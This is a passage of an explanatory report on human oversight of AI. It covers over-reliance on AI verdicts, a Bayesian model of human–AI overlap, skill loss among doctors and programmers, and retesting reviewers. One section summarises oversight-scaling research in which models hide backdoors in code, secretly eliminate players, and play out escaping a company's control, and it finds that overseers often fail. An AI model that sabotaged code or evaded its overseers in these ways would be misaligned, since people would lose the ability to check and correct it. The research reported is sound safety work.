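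Another group saw two versions of the AI's output, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This simple form of debate avoided over-reliance, but people scored 64.9%, no better than without help. The researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides. The two versions together were also twice as long as any other form of help, and people may have ignored them.

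Paying people for accuracy did not stop them from over-relying on the AI either. The researchers offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they judged at least 80% of their sentences correctly. Among people without AI help, those offered the bonus scored 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% for those who weren't. But people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much, even with the bonus. Larger payments had reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, perhaps because anyone can see that a route crosses a wall, while someone trying to check a fact carefully may still not know what to check.

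People took longer per sentence with every form of help, and longest with the search results alone. A company short of reviewing hours would therefore have to weigh the gain in accuracy against the extra time, much as it would when choosing between the paragraphs and the explanations that Si and colleagues tested.

Sources may help less when they come attached to an answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes 46 physicians who answered medical questions alone and then with an AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI's answer had a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one. But physicians resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it had a supporting citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. The questions with supporting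 citations may have differed in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if people treat a citation as a reason to stop checking.

### The same test after practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated the test with the same pool of workers, who by then had done more fact-checking for this and other projects. Individuals without help now scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, which narrowed the gap with the AI from 12.6 points to 5.0. Practice had apparently closed 60% of the gap, more than voting did in the first round, although some of the weaker workers may have left the pool, which would also raise the average.

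The best form of help had also changed. On the 280 uncertain sentences, practiced people scored 74.1% alone, and the selected evidence no longer made a clear difference. Seeing everything the AI produced, including its confidence, was the most leading form of help, and it now lowered their average score to 70.0%. With routing, the total was 90.3% when people voted without help, 90.5% when they saw the evidence, and 88.9% when they saw the full output.

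The first test suggested that people needed help finding evidence. The second suggests that they had partly lacked practice at searching, and that once they could find good sources themselves, the AI's selection of sources helped them little, though its wrong verdicts could still mislead them. If the billing company had bought an evidence tool because of the first test, it might now be paying for a tool its experienced reviewers no longer needed. But it would still need the tool for new reviewers, who would be more like the people in the first test.

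### When a stronger AI overtakes the team

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why the same kind of help can do harm at one time and good at another. In the model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity from some clues. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person makes one mistake, called *correlation neglect*. She treats the AI's estimate as if it came entirely from separate clues, so she counts the shared clues twice.

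Suppose the billing reviewer is estimating how much a change to the refund code will cost the company. She has 30 equally informative clues, and her background knowledge is worth another 30. She already has two thirds of the AI's clues. Let *a* be the number of clues the AI has, divided by 30, and *v* the overlap. If using background knowledge alone gives an average squared error of 1, the errors are

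person alone = 1/2

AI alone = 1/(1 + a)

person with AI = 1/(2 + a) + 2va/(2 + a)²

The first part of the last formula is the error she would have if she and the AI shared no clues. The second part is the cost of the overlap. As the AI gets stronger, the best arrangement changes twice:

| AI's clues | Clues she already has | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | **0.500** | 0.510 | 0.769 |
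| 30 | 20 | 0.500 | **0.481** | 0.500 |
| 45 | 30 | 0.500 | 0.449 | **0.400** |

When the AI has nine clues, she would do better without it, because the three new ones do not make up for counting the other six twice. When it has 30, it adds enough to help her, and she still has ten clues that it lacks. When it has 45, it has all her clues and more. It still improves her estimate, but she would do better to accept its estimate unchanged.

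Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would have errors of 0.491, 0.455 and 0.400, so they would never do worse than the better of the two alone. In the model, the only reason to leave the person out is that she combines the estimates incorrectly. Training or a better display that helped her separate new clues from shared ones would therefore keep her useful for longer.

The sequence depends on the overlap. If she has less than half of the AI's clues, even a weak AI helps her. Above a certain overlap, three quarters in this example, the two together never beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Amin and colleagues show that an AI that keeps improving eventually overtakes the team at any overlap, unless people get better at using it.

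The model fits the fact-checking results reasonably well. People who have learned to find good sources probably have more clues in common with the AI, so its evidence adds less and its verdict is more likely to repeat what they know. But Amin and colleagues have not measured this overlap in any real task. They also assume that people know exactly how accurate the AI is. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave the AI too little weight.

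### Newer models and larger gaps

Some evidence from medicine suggests that people contribute less as models improve. In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of AI answers to health questions, physicians could improve on answers from older models but not from newer ones. Reviews from 2026 found that doctors with a language model do better on average than doctors alone for several kinds of diagnosis, but *AI Consilium* notes that the size of the benefit varies across models and types of case. A trial with last year's model may therefore provide little evidence about this year's.

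Even a change of settings can alter the result. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested how well a model diagnosed patients after reading a clinician's opinion, which was sometimes deliberately misleading. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 was right 75.5% of the time on its own, and misleading opinions lowered this by 10.4 percentage points. With more reasoning, its accuracy rose to 82.5%, and misleading opinions lowered it by only 1.7 to 4.4 points. A hospital that tested the model without extended reasoning but used it with more would overestimate how much a mistaken doctor could mislead it.

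In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap grows, using AI models as both overseers and opponents. They rated the models' general ability on the scale used for chess players, where a player 400 points ahead is expected to score about 91%. They had models compete in four games and fitted curves relating performance in each game to general ability.

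The researchers used the curves to study a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Every link has to hold. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated the chance of success as follows:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
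| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping a company's control | 9.4% |

With the same gap in general ability, the overseer had about a one in two chance of success in one game and one in ten in another. In debate, extra ability helped judges but gave debaters almost no advantage. In the code game, extra ability helped attackers more than defenders. Overseers' chances fell further when the system they oversaw was stronger.

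These figures do not predict how people would perform. Engels and colleagues note that many of the hidden flaws would be obvious to a human, and that acting out an escape is very different from escaping. The models tested are also much less capable than today's. But the results give the billing company reason not to assume that a reviewer who handles an agent's ordinary bugs will do as well with deliberate sabotage, or with the next agent.

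### Skills that fade or never form

The overseer's unaided ability can also fall. Sánchez reviews a Polish study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) of doctors who had begun using AI in some of their colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, down from 28.4% before they started using it. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so something else may have changed between them.

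A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
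|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse after using the AI than before. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group. For experienced doctors, the uncertainty range is about 23% to 31%, which just excludes a fall as large as the Polish one.

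Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. Even so, an overseer who uses AI every day could still perform worse when it fails and they have to work without it.

Beginners risk never acquiring the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a Python library they did not know. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without it. The largest difference was in finding and explaining errors in code, the skill a reviewer most needs. The assistant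 did not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to it.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and sorted the users into six patterns. People who asked about concepts, asked for explanations along with code, or generated code and then worked to understand it averaged between 65% and 86%. People who delegated the work, gradually came to rely on the AI, or had it fix their errors averaged between 24% and 39%. The groups were tiny, and because people chose their own methods, the more careful users might have learned more anyway.

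A company cannot see this difference in the work. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, points out that programmers who use AI to replace practice can produce the same output as those who use it to support practice. Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, tracking both their records on a website where they could use AI and their entry to supervised contests that banned it. The patterns are consistent with the contests selecting people who had used AI to support their practice and excluding those who had used it as a replacement. So the billing company can't infer from a reviewer's good assisted work that she would notice a fault the AI missed.

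### When to measure again

The billing company should repeat its test whenever the AI or its settings change. A routing rule can go from helpful to harmful without any change in the people. If the fact-checking AI had been right on 75% of the 280 uncertain sentences, sending them to people who were right on 71.3% would have lowered overall accuracy by about half a point. A better AI would probably also be unsure about different sentences, so the company would have to choose a new threshold.

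The test should also be repeated when the reviewers change. Reviewers who have practiced for several months may need less help, or a different kind, and new recruits should have their own test. Someone who performs well with only the evidence should not automatically get the AI's verdicts too.

Changes in the available information are easier to overlook. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap between a person and an AI should stay roughly constant as models improve, as long as the AI uses the same information. If the company gives its agent access to customer complaints that only the reviewer used to read, the overlap could rise sharply even though the model hasn't changed. A move from small bug fixes to large redesigns would also be a reason to repeat the test, because the gap depends on the task.

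Skill can fade without any such event, so the company also needs a regular unaided test. It should give this test while reviewers are still using AI in their other work, as in the Polish study, because they will be in that condition when the AI fails. Sánchez similarly recommends measuring clinicians directly with and without AI.

In each repeat test, the company can detect most changes by scoring the reviewer alone, the reviewer with her current tools, and the AI alone on the same set of cases. It does not need to test every combination of tools again. It should score the cases the AI gets wrong separately. If it prepares a large pool of cases in advance and draws new ones at random for each test, reviewers cannot rely on memory and the tests will be about equally hard. With 280 cases, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about five points, so the company should not replace a tool because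 of a two-point drop between tests, but it should investigate a ten-point drop.
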